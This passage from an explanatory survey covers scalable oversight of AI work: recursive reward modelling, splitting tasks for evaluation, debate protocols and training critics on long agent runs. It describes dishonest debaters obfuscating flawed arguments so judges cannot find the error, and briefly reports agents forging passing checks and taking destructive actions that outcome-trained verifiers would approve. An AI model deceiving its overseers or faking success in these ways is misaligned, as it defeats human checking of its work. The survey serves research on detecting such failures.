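*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, a way to train models on tasks that people can't evaluate unaided. A developer first uses human feedback to train a model on a simple task. That model then helps people evaluate a second model on a harder task, the second model helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

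One of their examples is a model that writes fantasy novels. Judging a novel takes a long time because someone has to read all of it. Assistant models could summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose, and a person could judge the novel from their reports. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, so people can train the assistants with ordinary feedback.

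The assistants' jobs have to cover every part of the evaluation. If no assistant checks whether the plot is consistent, the model writing the novel isn't penalized for an inconsistent one. Leike and colleagues suggest having one model propose how to divide the evaluation and another point out what the proposal leaves out. They leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants lead to larger ones in the models they help to train.

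CriticGPT is a single step of recursive reward modelling, in which one model helps a person check an answer. A further step might be a second model that helps contractors check the critic's comments. McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know when a further step would become appropriate, or whether critiques would work well for recursive reward modelling at all.

### Summarising whole books

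OpenAI tested the general idea on a long task before it built CriticGPT. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words, although the models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. The procedure works like this:

1. A simple program cuts the book into short chunks.
2. The model summarises each chunk. It also sees as many of the preceding summaries as will fit, so that it knows the story so far.
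3. The program joins a group of neighbouring summaries, typically 10 to 13 at the start of a book, and the model summarises the group.
4. The process repeats until one summary covers the whole book.

Each summary is five to ten times shorter than its input. If every level shortens the text eightfold, a 100,000-word novel shrinks to 12,500 words, then to about 1,600, and then to about 200.

Labellers wrote example summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. They judged each summary only against the text the model had been given, which might be a chunk of the book or a group of earlier summaries. Nobody had to read a whole book to provide training data. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the data without splitting the books would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

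They tested the model on 40 popular books published in 2020, which it couldn't have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that human summaries sometimes received too. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

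Ratings of whole-book summaries were also lower than ratings at any single level of the process. Errors accumulate because the model treats the summaries from the level below as fact. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. A summary at the next level could repeat this claim and still be faithful to its input, so a labeller at that level would have no reason to object.

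Wu and colleagues describe another problem that more accurate summaries wouldn't solve. A novel may build resentment between two characters through dozens of small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The summary of the whole book then omits one of its main themes. Similarly, a critic could miss the diffuse failures that Rahman and colleagues found in agent runs, because no single piece contains a decision bad enough to report.

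Splitting makes the result easier to audit, because a person who doubts a sentence in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage. Current models can read far more than 2,048 tokens, so they no longer need such small chunks, but the people who rate their work still can't read a novel for every training example.

### Where to cut

A developer can divide work in several ways, and each tends to miss a different kind of error.

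| Way of cutting | What one check covers | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| By reasoning step or action | One step of an argument or run | A step that is wrong only because of something much earlier |
| By file | One file of a code change | Two files that disagree |
| By phase of a run | Planning, acting or checking results | A plan that a later observation contradicts |
| By requirement | The whole work, against one demand | Anything that nobody listed as a requirement |
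| By causal graph | Steps that depend on one another | Dependencies missing from the graph |

Splitting work by requirement narrows the question the critic has to answer, as the checklists of Raghavendra and colleagues did for code. Unlike with the other ways of splitting, the critic may still need to read everything.

Three existing systems for diagnosing failed agent runs each resemble one of these approaches. AgentDebugger gives a model a list of error types organised by phase. CHIEF turns the run into a causal graph and works backwards from the failure to find the step that, done differently, would have changed the outcome. AgentRX flags steps that violate explicit constraints, then has a model choose among them.

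### How TrajDebug traces an error

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares all three with its own system, which checks a run step by step. The system looks for the critical error, the earliest step the agent would have had to get right for the task to succeed.

A failed run contains many errors that don't matter. Annotators found an average of 7.6 errors per run in a sample of 50 failed runs. Agents later repaired 62% of the non-critical errors, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed. TrajDebug therefore traces each error through the rest of the run to see what happened to it.

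One of the paper's examples is a 49-step run in which an airline customer wants to move two flights by a day and upgrade to business class if the upgrade costs no more than $200. The agent moves the flights and calculates that upgrading both would cost $408. At step 25 it offers to upgrade only the outbound flight for $152. The airline's policy requires the same cabin class throughout a reservation, so this upgrade is impossible. The agent tries one payment method after another and finally transfers the customer to a person.

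TrajDebug analyses the run in four stages:

1. **Shorten the history.** A model writes three versions of every step, of up to 3,000, 1,200 and 600 characters. Later stages use the long versions for the steps they are examining and the short ones for background.
2. **Find errors.** A model examines each step together with the steps before it. To report an error, it must quote both the wrong statement and the text that the statement contradicts, which may come from the task, an earlier step, the environment's response or the same step. In the airline run, it makes 15 reports.
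3. **Follow each error.** The system groups reports that contradict the same thing, which leaves nine errors. It drops those that the agent repaired cheaply or that had no lasting effect. It keeps errors that caused an irreversible action, that persisted in later steps or the final result, or that took more than half the run to repair. Four remain.
4. **Choose the critical one.** A model compares the remaining errors. At step 13, the agent had forgotten a $30 insurance fee, but this didn't prevent the upgrade. The errors at steps 33 and 39 were payment mistakes that arose only because the agent was attempting something impossible. The model chooses step 25, which is also the annotators' answer.

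### Does splitting the run help?

Qi and colleagues tested the systems on 869 failed runs from seven sources. They annotated 486 of these themselves, 400 from customer service and 86 from software engineering. Every method in the table uses the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the scores measure how often each method named the exact step.

| Method | Customer service (29 steps on average) | Software (120 steps on average) | Average of seven sources | Tokens used |
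|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one prompt | 42.8% | 17.4% | 25.7% | 1× |
| Whole run, majority vote of 40 answers | not given | not given | 29.6% | 41× |
| AgentDebugger | 26.0% | 10.5% | 23.7% | 41× |
| CHIEF | 26.8% | 2.3% | 18.8% | 9× |
| AgentRX | 36.3% | 5.8% | 23.1% | 6× |
| TrajDebug | 52.8% | 24.4% | 34.1% | 40× |

AgentDebugger, CHIEF and AgentRX all did worse on average than giving the model the whole run in a single prompt, so splitting the diagnosis into stages doesn't help by itself. TrajDebug scored 8.4 points higher than the single prompt but used 40 times as many tokens. Generating repeated answers and taking a vote, with about as many tokens as TrajDebug, gained 3.9 points, so nearly half of TrajDebug's improvement may come from the extra computation.

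Another alternative is to use a stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 31.3% when given the whole run in one prompt. This figure may be too high, because annotators of the 486 new runs saw suggestions from three models, including Gemini. Gemini's suggestion matched the final label in 77% of the customer-service runs.

The other scores also warrant some caution, because Qi and colleagues ran the competing systems themselves and TrajDebug's lead over the single prompt on software is only six runs (21 correct versus 15).

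The most informative result comes from a test that replaced TrajDebug's shortened histories with text cut off at a length limit. Accuracy on customer service fell from 52.8% to 20.0%, less than half the score of the single prompt. Checking step by step was therefore less accurate than not splitting the run when each check lacked the right background.

The final stage also depends heavily on access to the whole run. It receives a shortened version of every step and may choose an error that the earlier stages dropped or never found, provided it can give evidence. In 197 of TrajDebug's 363 correct answers (54%), the right step was not among the remaining candidates, so the last model had to choose a step outside them.

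Better diagnoses helped agents somewhat. When an agent used TrajDebug's feedback to retry the tasks it had failed, its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. The rate rose to 87.3% with feedback from a single-prompt diagnosis. Part of each gain probably comes from having a second attempt.

### Errors that lie between the pieces

A critic that checks a code change file by file will pass both halves of the milliseconds bug, because neither `timing.py` nor `retry.py` is wrong by itself. If the change is approved whenever every file passes, even a critic that judges single files perfectly will let the bug through.

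TrajDebug's annotations give a rough idea of how common this problem is in agent runs. For each critical error, annotators recorded what it contradicted.

| What the critical error contradicts | Customer service | Software |
|---|---|---|
| The task's instructions | 52.4% | 73.4% |
| An earlier step or observation | 46.3% | 24.1% |
| Something in the same step | 1.3% | 2.5% |

A critic that saw each step in isolation would have the evidence to catch very few of these errors. If it also saw the task's instructions with every step, it would have the evidence for about half of the customer-service errors and three quarters of the software errors. For the rest, it would also need the relevant part of the history. The exact shares are uncertain because annotators agreed only moderately well on these categories.

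One way to catch errors between files is to have the critic write down what each file promises and what it expects from the others. For the milliseconds change, the notes could be:

- `timing.py`: `elapsed` returns a time in milliseconds.
- `retry.py`: the timeout check expects `elapsed` to return seconds.

A second pass can find the conflict by comparing the notes, without rereading the code, but only if the notes include units. A note that `elapsed` "returns the time since the start" is true both before and after the change, so comparing the notes would not reveal the bug. Somebody has to anticipate which properties matter, so this method also needs the exhaustive list that Leike and colleagues asked for.

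TrajDebug deals with a similar problem in its shortened histories. It prompts the model to copy numbers with their units, quoted constraints and error messages exactly, even in the shortest version. A constraint from the first step can then still be available when the hundredth is checked. Keeping these details for every step and rereading them at each check probably accounts for much of the 40-fold cost.

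Another way is to show the critic both sides of every connection. A project with 50 files has 1,225 possible pairs, but most pairs are unconnected. If each file calls four others, the critic has 200 connections to check in addition to the 50 files. The extra checks produce more false alarms, as extra steps do in a long agent run. If the checks are independent and each has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the chance of wrongly flagging a sound project rises from 22% to 71%.

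Even then, some connections don't appear in the code. One program may write dates to a file with the day first, and another may read them with the month first. Neither program calls the other, so a critic that follows function calls would never compare them. Checking files in pairs can also miss an error that depends on three files.

These additions bring back some of the difficulty that splitting was meant to remove. They still make sense when the pieces are large and the connections between them are few and well documented, because the critic then has much less to consider at once.

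### Obfuscated arguments

In the cases discussed so far, the person or program dividing the work is trying to make errors easier to find, but in debate, a model defending a wrong answer may choose how to divide it.

Debate can settle a long dispute quickly by splitting it into parts. One model divides its claim into smaller claims, and its opponent chooses one to challenge. They repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a person to check. If each round halves the argument, about ten rounds reduce 1,000 steps to one.

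*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of splitting with code review. A reviewer model reports that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author model traces the function to show that the value is right. The reviewer then challenges one line of the trace, a call to a library, and the author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system uses a different version. A person now only has to look up the version number, without having to understand the rest of the change.

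This works because the reviewer knows where the flaw is. But in tests with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano (2020, *Debate update*) found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They offer no solution and suggest that it may limit both debate and amplification, a related method that also breaks hard questions into easier ones.

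For example, suppose a number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Finding them is so hard that RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do it.

A dishonest debater claims that a large composite number is prime. It divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters can run a primality test, so they know that at least one range does contain a factor. But the honest debater has to choose a range to challenge, and it can't find the right one without factoring the number. If it picks a range with no factor, the dishonest debater wins the rest of the debate by telling the truth.

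A debater that guesses which part of each claim is false will rarely reach the flaw. If each claim has five parts, only one of them false, and the debate lasts six rounds, it will reach the flaw on average once in 5^6 = 15,625 debates.

A critic may also have good evidence that a long piece of work is wrong, such as an impossible final result, without being able to say where the error is. If the critic's reward depends on naming the error, it gets no credit for being right about the work as a whole. This can happen even when the author is honest, because a long argument with many plausible steps can be just as hard to search when the mistake is accidental as when it is deliberate.

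### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate in which the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives probabilities for these, including how they depend on one another.
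3. The prover chooses a smaller claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that claim. In the last round, a person judges the claim directly.

The prover earns points by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and the estimator loses the same number. In each round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability for a claim with what its probabilities for the smaller claims imply. The last comparison uses the person's judgement instead. The prover also earns points at the start if the estimator's first probability supports the prover's answer.

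Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can still reject the whole claim without locating the flaw, by assigning equal probability to each of the ten cases in which exactly one part is false. Under this estimate, each part is 90% likely to be true even though the whole claim is certainly false.

The prover now has to find a mistake in these probabilities. If it picks a part at random and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 when the part is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Its average gain is

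0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

It can make a profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win under this protocol if its argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that beats it on average without needing vastly more computation, even if the dishonest argument is obfuscated.

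The first result needs two assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly. Its argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most

ρ × ε

A low ρ means the argument is stable. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning a randomly chosen quarter of the favourable studies removes the majority. Each favourable study then changes with probability 1/4 and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

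Code is often much less stable. If a program works only when all ten of its parts are correct, one faulty part chosen at random changes each part's verdict with probability 1/10 but always breaks the program. Here ρ is 10, the highest possible value for ten parts. The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With five parts and six rounds, an argument with ρ = 2 needs on the order of 64 debates, while one in which every part is essential has ρ = 5 and needs on the order of 15,625, which is no better than guessing.

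The natural rule for combining verdicts, that work is correct only if every piece is correct, is therefore the worst case for this protocol. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that an author can make an argument about code more stable by supplying many tests, so that the code is still probably right even if the estimator rates any one of them as doubtful. For claims that need exact reasoning, such as mathematical ones, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

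The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it means the protocol can't confirm some true answers that both models can identify.

There are other limits too:

- The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so each split has to be small.
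- The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions. It doesn't ensure that the right side wins every debate.
- The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but the procedure it uses to build one requires the correct answers. In practice, training would have to find the estimator some other way.
- The theory assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues name systematic human errors as a problem for future work.

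An earlier version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues had a mistake in its main theorem, which the current version corrects by changing the definition of stability. The results are theoretical, and the paper leaves open how to apply them when training language models.

The protocol suggests a change to how developers reward critics. CriticGPT's format has no natural way to flag a code change as probably faulty without locating the fault. An estimator could give such a code change a low probability of being correct, and its author would then have to supply more evidence, such as better tests. Rewarding a critic only for naming planted bugs doesn't train it to request that evidence.

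## Training critics on long agent runs

Splitting a long task keeps each check close in size to the short answers that critics are trained on. Developers can also train critics on long runs. If those critics then do well on long runs, the earlier limits came mostly from the training data, not the method. Several groups tried this in 2026. They all used real agent runs but trained their critics to do different things: label each step correctly, predict whether the run succeeded, or give advice that a stronger model rates highly.

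### Scout's training data

Rahman and colleagues, who built the TRAVERSE benchmark, also trained a verifier called Scout. It is a version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and is far smaller than the judges they compared it with. Scout reads a whole run, reasons about every step and labels each one correct or incorrect.

The team started from 2,416 software and terminal runs with every step labeled correct or incorrect. Only about 9% of the 74,739 steps are wrong. Labels alone don't show a model how to reason, so the team gave Gemini 3 Flash each run with its labels and had it explain each label. Gemini rewrote its explanation until the verdicts matched the labels exactly. The team then used 1,904 of these runs to train Scout, first by imitating the explanations and then by reinforcement learning.

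Gemini had the answer in advance, much as CriticGPT's contractors knew where the planted bug was. But the check covers only the verdicts, so if Gemini correctly marks step 12 as wrong but gives a mistaken reason, the explanation still passes and Scout learns to imitate it.

The labels also determine which runs count as flawed. Annotators marked no mistake in 588 failed runs, so every step in them is labelled correct, and Scout's training appears to treat each of these runs as correct overall. Judging by the published totals, they make up roughly two fifths of the 1,328 "correct" runs in the data. If so, Scout is learning to approve runs that failed without any single identifiable mistake.

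### How the reward works

During reinforcement learning, Scout writes four analyses of each run, and a program compares their verdicts with the labels. The algorithm, GRPO, raises the probability of analyses that score above the average of the four. If all four get the same score, Scout learns nothing from that run.

Two simple rewards work badly on long runs. The first gives credit only if every label is right. A critic that labels each step correctly 95% of the time would get all 30 steps of a run right only 21% of the time, so it would usually get no reward. The second averages two recalls: the share of correct steps that the critic labels correct (R_c) and the share of wrong steps that it labels wrong (R_i). A critic that calls every step correct then scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5 without finding any mistakes.

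Rahman and colleagues multiply the two recalls instead. The full reward is

0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict

On a flawed run, the step score is R_c × R_i. On a correct run, it is 1 if Scout labels every step as correct and 0 otherwise. The verdict score is 1 if Scout is right about whether the run contains a mistake and 0 otherwise.

| Scout's labels on a flawed run | Average of recalls | Product of recalls | Full reward |
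|---|---|---|---|
| Every step correct | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Every step wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right on 90% of correct steps and 60% of wrong ones | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.678 |

In the last row, the full reward is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 = 0.678. The verdict term matters most early in training, when all four analyses may fail to catch any wrong step. The product is then zero for all of them, but an analysis that correctly reports that there is a mistake somewhere still earns 0.3.

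The same formula can favour different critics on short and long runs. In the earlier arithmetic, the sensitive critic catches 80% of wrong steps and wrongly flags 3% of correct ones, while the cautious critic catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.5%. If half of the runs are flawed and the critics judge each step independently, then on five-step runs with one wrong step in each flawed run, the sensitive critic earns an average reward of 0.82 and the cautious one 0.74. On 31-step runs with six wrong steps in each flawed run, which is close to Scout's data, the sensitive critic earns 0.62 and the cautious one 0.75. The sensitive critic loses most of its reward on correct runs, because it flags at least one step in 61% of them. Training on longer runs can therefore push a critic towards fewer false alarms, even if the method stays the same.

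However, the reward gives the first mistake no extra weight, so Scout can score highly without locating it. Suppose a run has seven wrong steps, about the average for flawed terminal runs, and Scout labels everything correctly except the first mistake. Its reward is still 0.7 × 6/7 + 0.3 = 0.9, even though it names the wrong step as the first mistake.

### What Scout achieved

The team tested Scout on 258 runs kept out of its training, 207 from terminal tasks and 51 from software tasks. They report that Scout located the first mistake more accurately than the frontier judges and avoided their tendency to flag far too many or far too few runs. The preprint's text doesn't include the localisation scores, so it is unclear how much more accurate Scout was.

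They also report that Scout could locate mistakes in the science runs even though its training included no science, which is some evidence that the skill transfers between subjects. But the science runs are only about a third as long as the training runs, so the result is little evidence of how well Scout would do on runs longer than those it was trained on.

The preprint gives more detail on selection, in which Scout picks the attempt it rates most likely to be correct. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

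| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8% | 75.6% |
| One attempt by GPT-5.4 | 81.8% | 76.2% |
| One attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.4% | 76.8% |
| Run chosen by Gemini 3.0 Flash | 80.9% | 77.4% |
| Run chosen by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 75.8% |
| Run chosen by Scout | 90.2% | 78.0% |

Scout did best on both benchmarks, but its margins are small in absolute terms. It leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by about five of the 89 tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and Gemini 3.0 Flash by three of the 500 issues on SWE-bench Verified. On the science tasks, using Scout to choose among 16 attempts raised the success rate from 50.1% to 53.2%.

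Scout's training runs came from the same two families of benchmarks, and most were terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues describe removing overlap for the 258-run test set but not for the selection tests. Scout may therefore have trained on other attempts at some of the selection tasks, which would help it recognise a correct solution without making it better at finding mistakes in general. This doubt applies less to the smaller gain on science.

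A verifier can also help select among runs without special training. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among five runs by GPT-5.5 on each terminal task and raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect selector would have reached 92.1%, because none of the five runs succeeded on the remaining tasks. The same project supplied the candidate runs for Scout's tests on the two coding benchmarks, though the published figures may not come from exactly the same set of runs.

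### Training on final outcomes

Step labels require people to read whole runs. If a task has tests, a developer can instead label every run automatically by whether its result passes them. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) used this approach to train a 30-billion-parameter verifier on about 119,000 coding runs, over 60 times as many as Scout.

They first gave GPT-5.5 a successful and a failed run for the same issue and asked it to explain what made the difference. They then trained the verifier to imitate 10,390 of these explanations, each adapted to cover a single run. The rest of the data was used for reinforcement learning, in which the verifier read a run, wrote an analysis and predicted whether the run had passed its tests. It received a reward of +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong prediction or an answer the program couldn't read.

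On 43,445 runs from issues kept out of training, accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after imitation and 78% after reinforcement learning. About 66% of the test runs had passed, so a program that always predicts success would match the accuracy of the imitation-trained model. Imitation did raise recall on failed runs from almost zero to 62%, but the model then wrongly rejected a third of the successful runs.

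Reinforcement learning mostly corrected that problem. The final model recognised 85% of successful runs and 64% of failed ones. Its results varied between the three sources of tasks. On R2E-Gym, it scored 62%, below the 68% it would have scored by always predicting success. Hu and Chong suggest this could be because less of the training data came from that source.

All the runs came from one coding model in one agent framework, so the test doesn't show how well the verifier would judge another agent's runs. Hu and Chong also discarded runs that were longer than 64,000 tokens or submitted no code change, which together made up 16% of the original data. The verifier therefore wasn't trained on the longest runs, which are often the hardest for people to check.

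### Rewarding a critique for a successful revision

A correct verdict doesn't help an agent fix its work. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded critiques based on the revisions they led to. Their critic reads a solution to a programming problem and writes an analysis, suggestions and a verdict. Another model uses the critique to revise the solution, and the critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise.

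The researchers first used test results to help a model write good example critiques. They then trained the critic to imitate those critiques without seeing the test results, and afterward applied reinforcement learning. The critic and the programmer both started from Qwen2.5-Coder, and the table shows how they did on CodeContests. "Fixed" is the share of all solutions that went from wrong to right, and "broken" is the share that went from right to wrong.

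| Feedback | Correct after revision | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88% | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation only | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15% | 8.12% | 0.85% |

The trained critic fixed about twice as many solutions as the untrained one and broke fewer than half as many. It couldn't run code during the test, but a single round of critique matched the 11.76% that the untrained model achieved with test results. Training can evidently teach a critic part of what it would learn from running a program, at least on short competition problems.

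The reward is noisy because it also depends on the model doing the revision. Suppose that model fixes the program 30% of the time after an accurate critique and 10% of the time after a useless one. If the critic writes one of each, the accurate critique alone leads to a fix 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9), and the useless one alone does 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). The other 66% of the time, both earn the same reward. Xie and colleagues found training unstable with PPO, the algorithm used for CriticGPT, and switched to GRPO partly to reduce this noise.

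The method takes more computation on long runs. Revising a competition program takes one response, but revising an agent's work may take a hundred steps. Scoring eight critiques of one run would then take 800 more agent steps, plus tests of the results. ExecCritic, the system that writes tests as critiques, reduces the computation needed for training by running each new test on existing fixes.

### Steering an agent during its run

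In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained critics that comment while an agent is still working. Every five or ten steps, the critic reads the run so far and checks for twelve kinds of error, such as repeating a failed step or misunderstanding the problem. It then gives a sentence or two of general guidance, and the agent decides what to do next.

These critics learned from another model's judgement, not from whether the task succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote example critiques of runs on 500 tasks, and small Qwen3 models learned to imitate them. A second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make the better of two responses more likely. The critic wrote ten critiques at each point, and Opus 4.6 picked the best and worst based on how correct and clear their guidance was.

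The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved. Only the 4B critic went through the second stage.

| Coding agent | No critic | Untrained 4B critic | Trained 4B critic | Trained 8B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 8.8% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 20.0% | 20.2% | 26.2% | 25.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.0% | 6.8% | 14.8% | 13.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 21.6% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 37.6% |
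| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.4% | 16.8% | 34.8% | 31.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.0% | 20.4% | 28.2% | 29.4% |

The better trained critic raised the success rate by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. These figures are slightly high, because for each entry Gandhi and colleagues report the better result from the two intervals, five steps or ten. But the trained critics beat the untrained one with every agent, so the gains don't come only from adding a second model.

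Some of the benefit came from getting agents to finish. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36% of its runs alone and 83% with the trained 8B critic. After step 100 of the 150 allowed, the critic's instructions tell it to recommend submitting any useful work, which is good advice but doesn't require finding an error. Stronger agents may gain less from such reminders. None of these agents solved more than 22% of the issues alone, whereas the agents in Scout's tests solved about 76% in one attempt.

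The small critics were also much worse than their teacher. In a sample of 132 critiques, another model judged 67% of the teacher's critiques both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the student's after the imitation stage. When Opus 4.6 itself was the critic, Qwen3-32B solved 26.8% of the issues.

When Opus 4.6 could suggest specific commands and code, Qwen3-32B's success rate rose further, to 40.6%. Gandhi and colleagues looked for copying in 50 tasks where Opus 4.6 commented every five steps. In 23 of them, more than 30% of the agent's final code came directly from the critic's comments, compared with one task when Opus 4.6 gave only general guidance. So an agent can do better because the critic has solved the problem for it. The same could happen under Xie and colleagues' reward, since a critique that dictates a working program gets the same reward as one that explains the bug.

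Other evidence suggests that runs are hard to judge before they end. In *Probe-and-Resume*, Xu, Ge and colleagues (2026) had critics rank possible continuations of unfinished terminal runs, and the rankings were only modestly better than chance. Giving the critics access to the environment helped little. Xu and colleagues recommend waiting until the agent says it has finished, then letting the critic experiment on a copy of the machine. If the critic rejects the work, the agent continues from where it stopped.

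This is consistent with the gains from steering, because a critic can detect that an agent has run the same failing command three times even if it can't predict whether the run will succeed. But this casts doubt on using such a critic to choose between two plausible plans.

In Rahman and colleagues' runs, noticing a mistake barely helped agents recover from it. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not their reasoning acknowledged the mistake, and terminal agents recovered in 18% of cases when they noticed it and 16% when they didn't. Rahman and colleagues hope that a verifier could warn an agent as soon as it makes its first mistake, and such a warning might come earlier or be more precise than the agent's own realisation. But a critic probably has to help the agent find a better approach as well as point out the mistake.

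### What each training signal leaves out

| Training signal | Example | What the developer needs | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on every step | Rahman and colleagues | People who read whole runs | Failures with no marked mistake |
| Final outcome | Hu and Chong | Tests for each task | Where and why a run went wrong |
| Success of the revised work | Xie and colleagues | Tests and a model that revises | Correct comments that the reviser can't use |
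| A stronger model's judgement | Gandhi and colleagues | A good teacher and judge | Errors that the teacher also misses |

Step labels are the most direct training for localisation, but they take a long time to produce. If two annotators each spend 15 minutes on a run, labelling 1,904 runs takes about 950 hours, not counting the time to settle disagreements. *TRAIL* (2025), one of the datasets that Rahman and colleagues drew on, has only 148 annotated runs. Annotators also often disagree about very long runs, as they did in LongRCA Bench.

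Outcome labels are easy to produce once the tests exist, which let Hu and Chong use so many runs. But with these labels, every step in a successful run counts as good, including harmful ones. Rahman and colleagues estimate that between 3 and 14 of the solved runs in their corpus included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. That is at most about 1% of the solved runs, so a verifier could approve every destructive one and lose almost no accuracy. In other runs, agents faked success, for example by forging a passing check. If the fake satisfies the test, a verifier trained on outcomes is rewarded for approving it.

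Step labels don't solve this problem either, because annotators often labelled the harmful steps as correct. A keyword search would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions. A developer who wants a critic to report harm probably has to label harm separately, even in runs that solve the task.

This choice of signal also affects whether a critic's explanations are useful to people. During reinforcement learning, Scout's reward depends only on its verdicts and SWE-Critix's only on its prediction, so a verifier can correctly predict that a run failed but attribute the failure to the wrong file without losing any reward. Hu and Chong leave checking their model's explanations to future work, and Scout's selection results measure only whether it chose a successful run. A verifier could choose well without finding any errors, by favouring runs in which the agent tested its work carefully.

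A person who has to approve a single run needs more than a score. If the verifier gives the run a 30% chance of being correct, the person still has to either find the problem or trust the score and reject the run. The ratings used to train CriticGPT at least depended on what its critiques said. A developer could use both signals, training the verdict on outcomes and having people rate a sample of the explanations, but those people would have the same difficulty checking long runs.

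### The method or the data

The results suggest that the training data explain a good part of the limits. Scout uses familiar training methods and a small model, yet it reportedly locates mistakes better than much larger models without this training. Work on other kinds of agents suggests the same. Lee, Prasad and colleagues argue in *PRInTS* that models trained to score steps in short reasoning can't handle the growing context of long searches for information, and they train one specifically for such searches. Singhi and colleagues (2026) found in *Think Twice, Act Once* that an off-the-shelf verifier didn't help agents with simulated household tasks, but one trained on artificially generated failures did, with the largest gains on long tasks involving several objects.

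But these studies differ in more than the length of their training examples. Scout also trains on natural errors, with a label on every step, and uses a different reward from CriticGPT's. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on short runs and another on long runs, with the same reward, then compare them on long runs. Repeating the test with planted errors would show how much the source of the errors matters.

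More data of the same kind may not be enough, since SWE-Critix still missed about a third of failed runs after training on 119,000 examples. Critics will also continue to have to judge runs longer than those they were trained on. Scout's imitation stage allowed up to 128,000 tokens of context, SWE-Critix's data stopped at 64,000, and the critics trained by Gandhi and colleagues could use about 32,000, so they lost part of any longer run. Runs on LoLBench, a benchmark of large software tasks cited by Hu and Chong, last 53 to 532 turns and contain millions of tokens on average.
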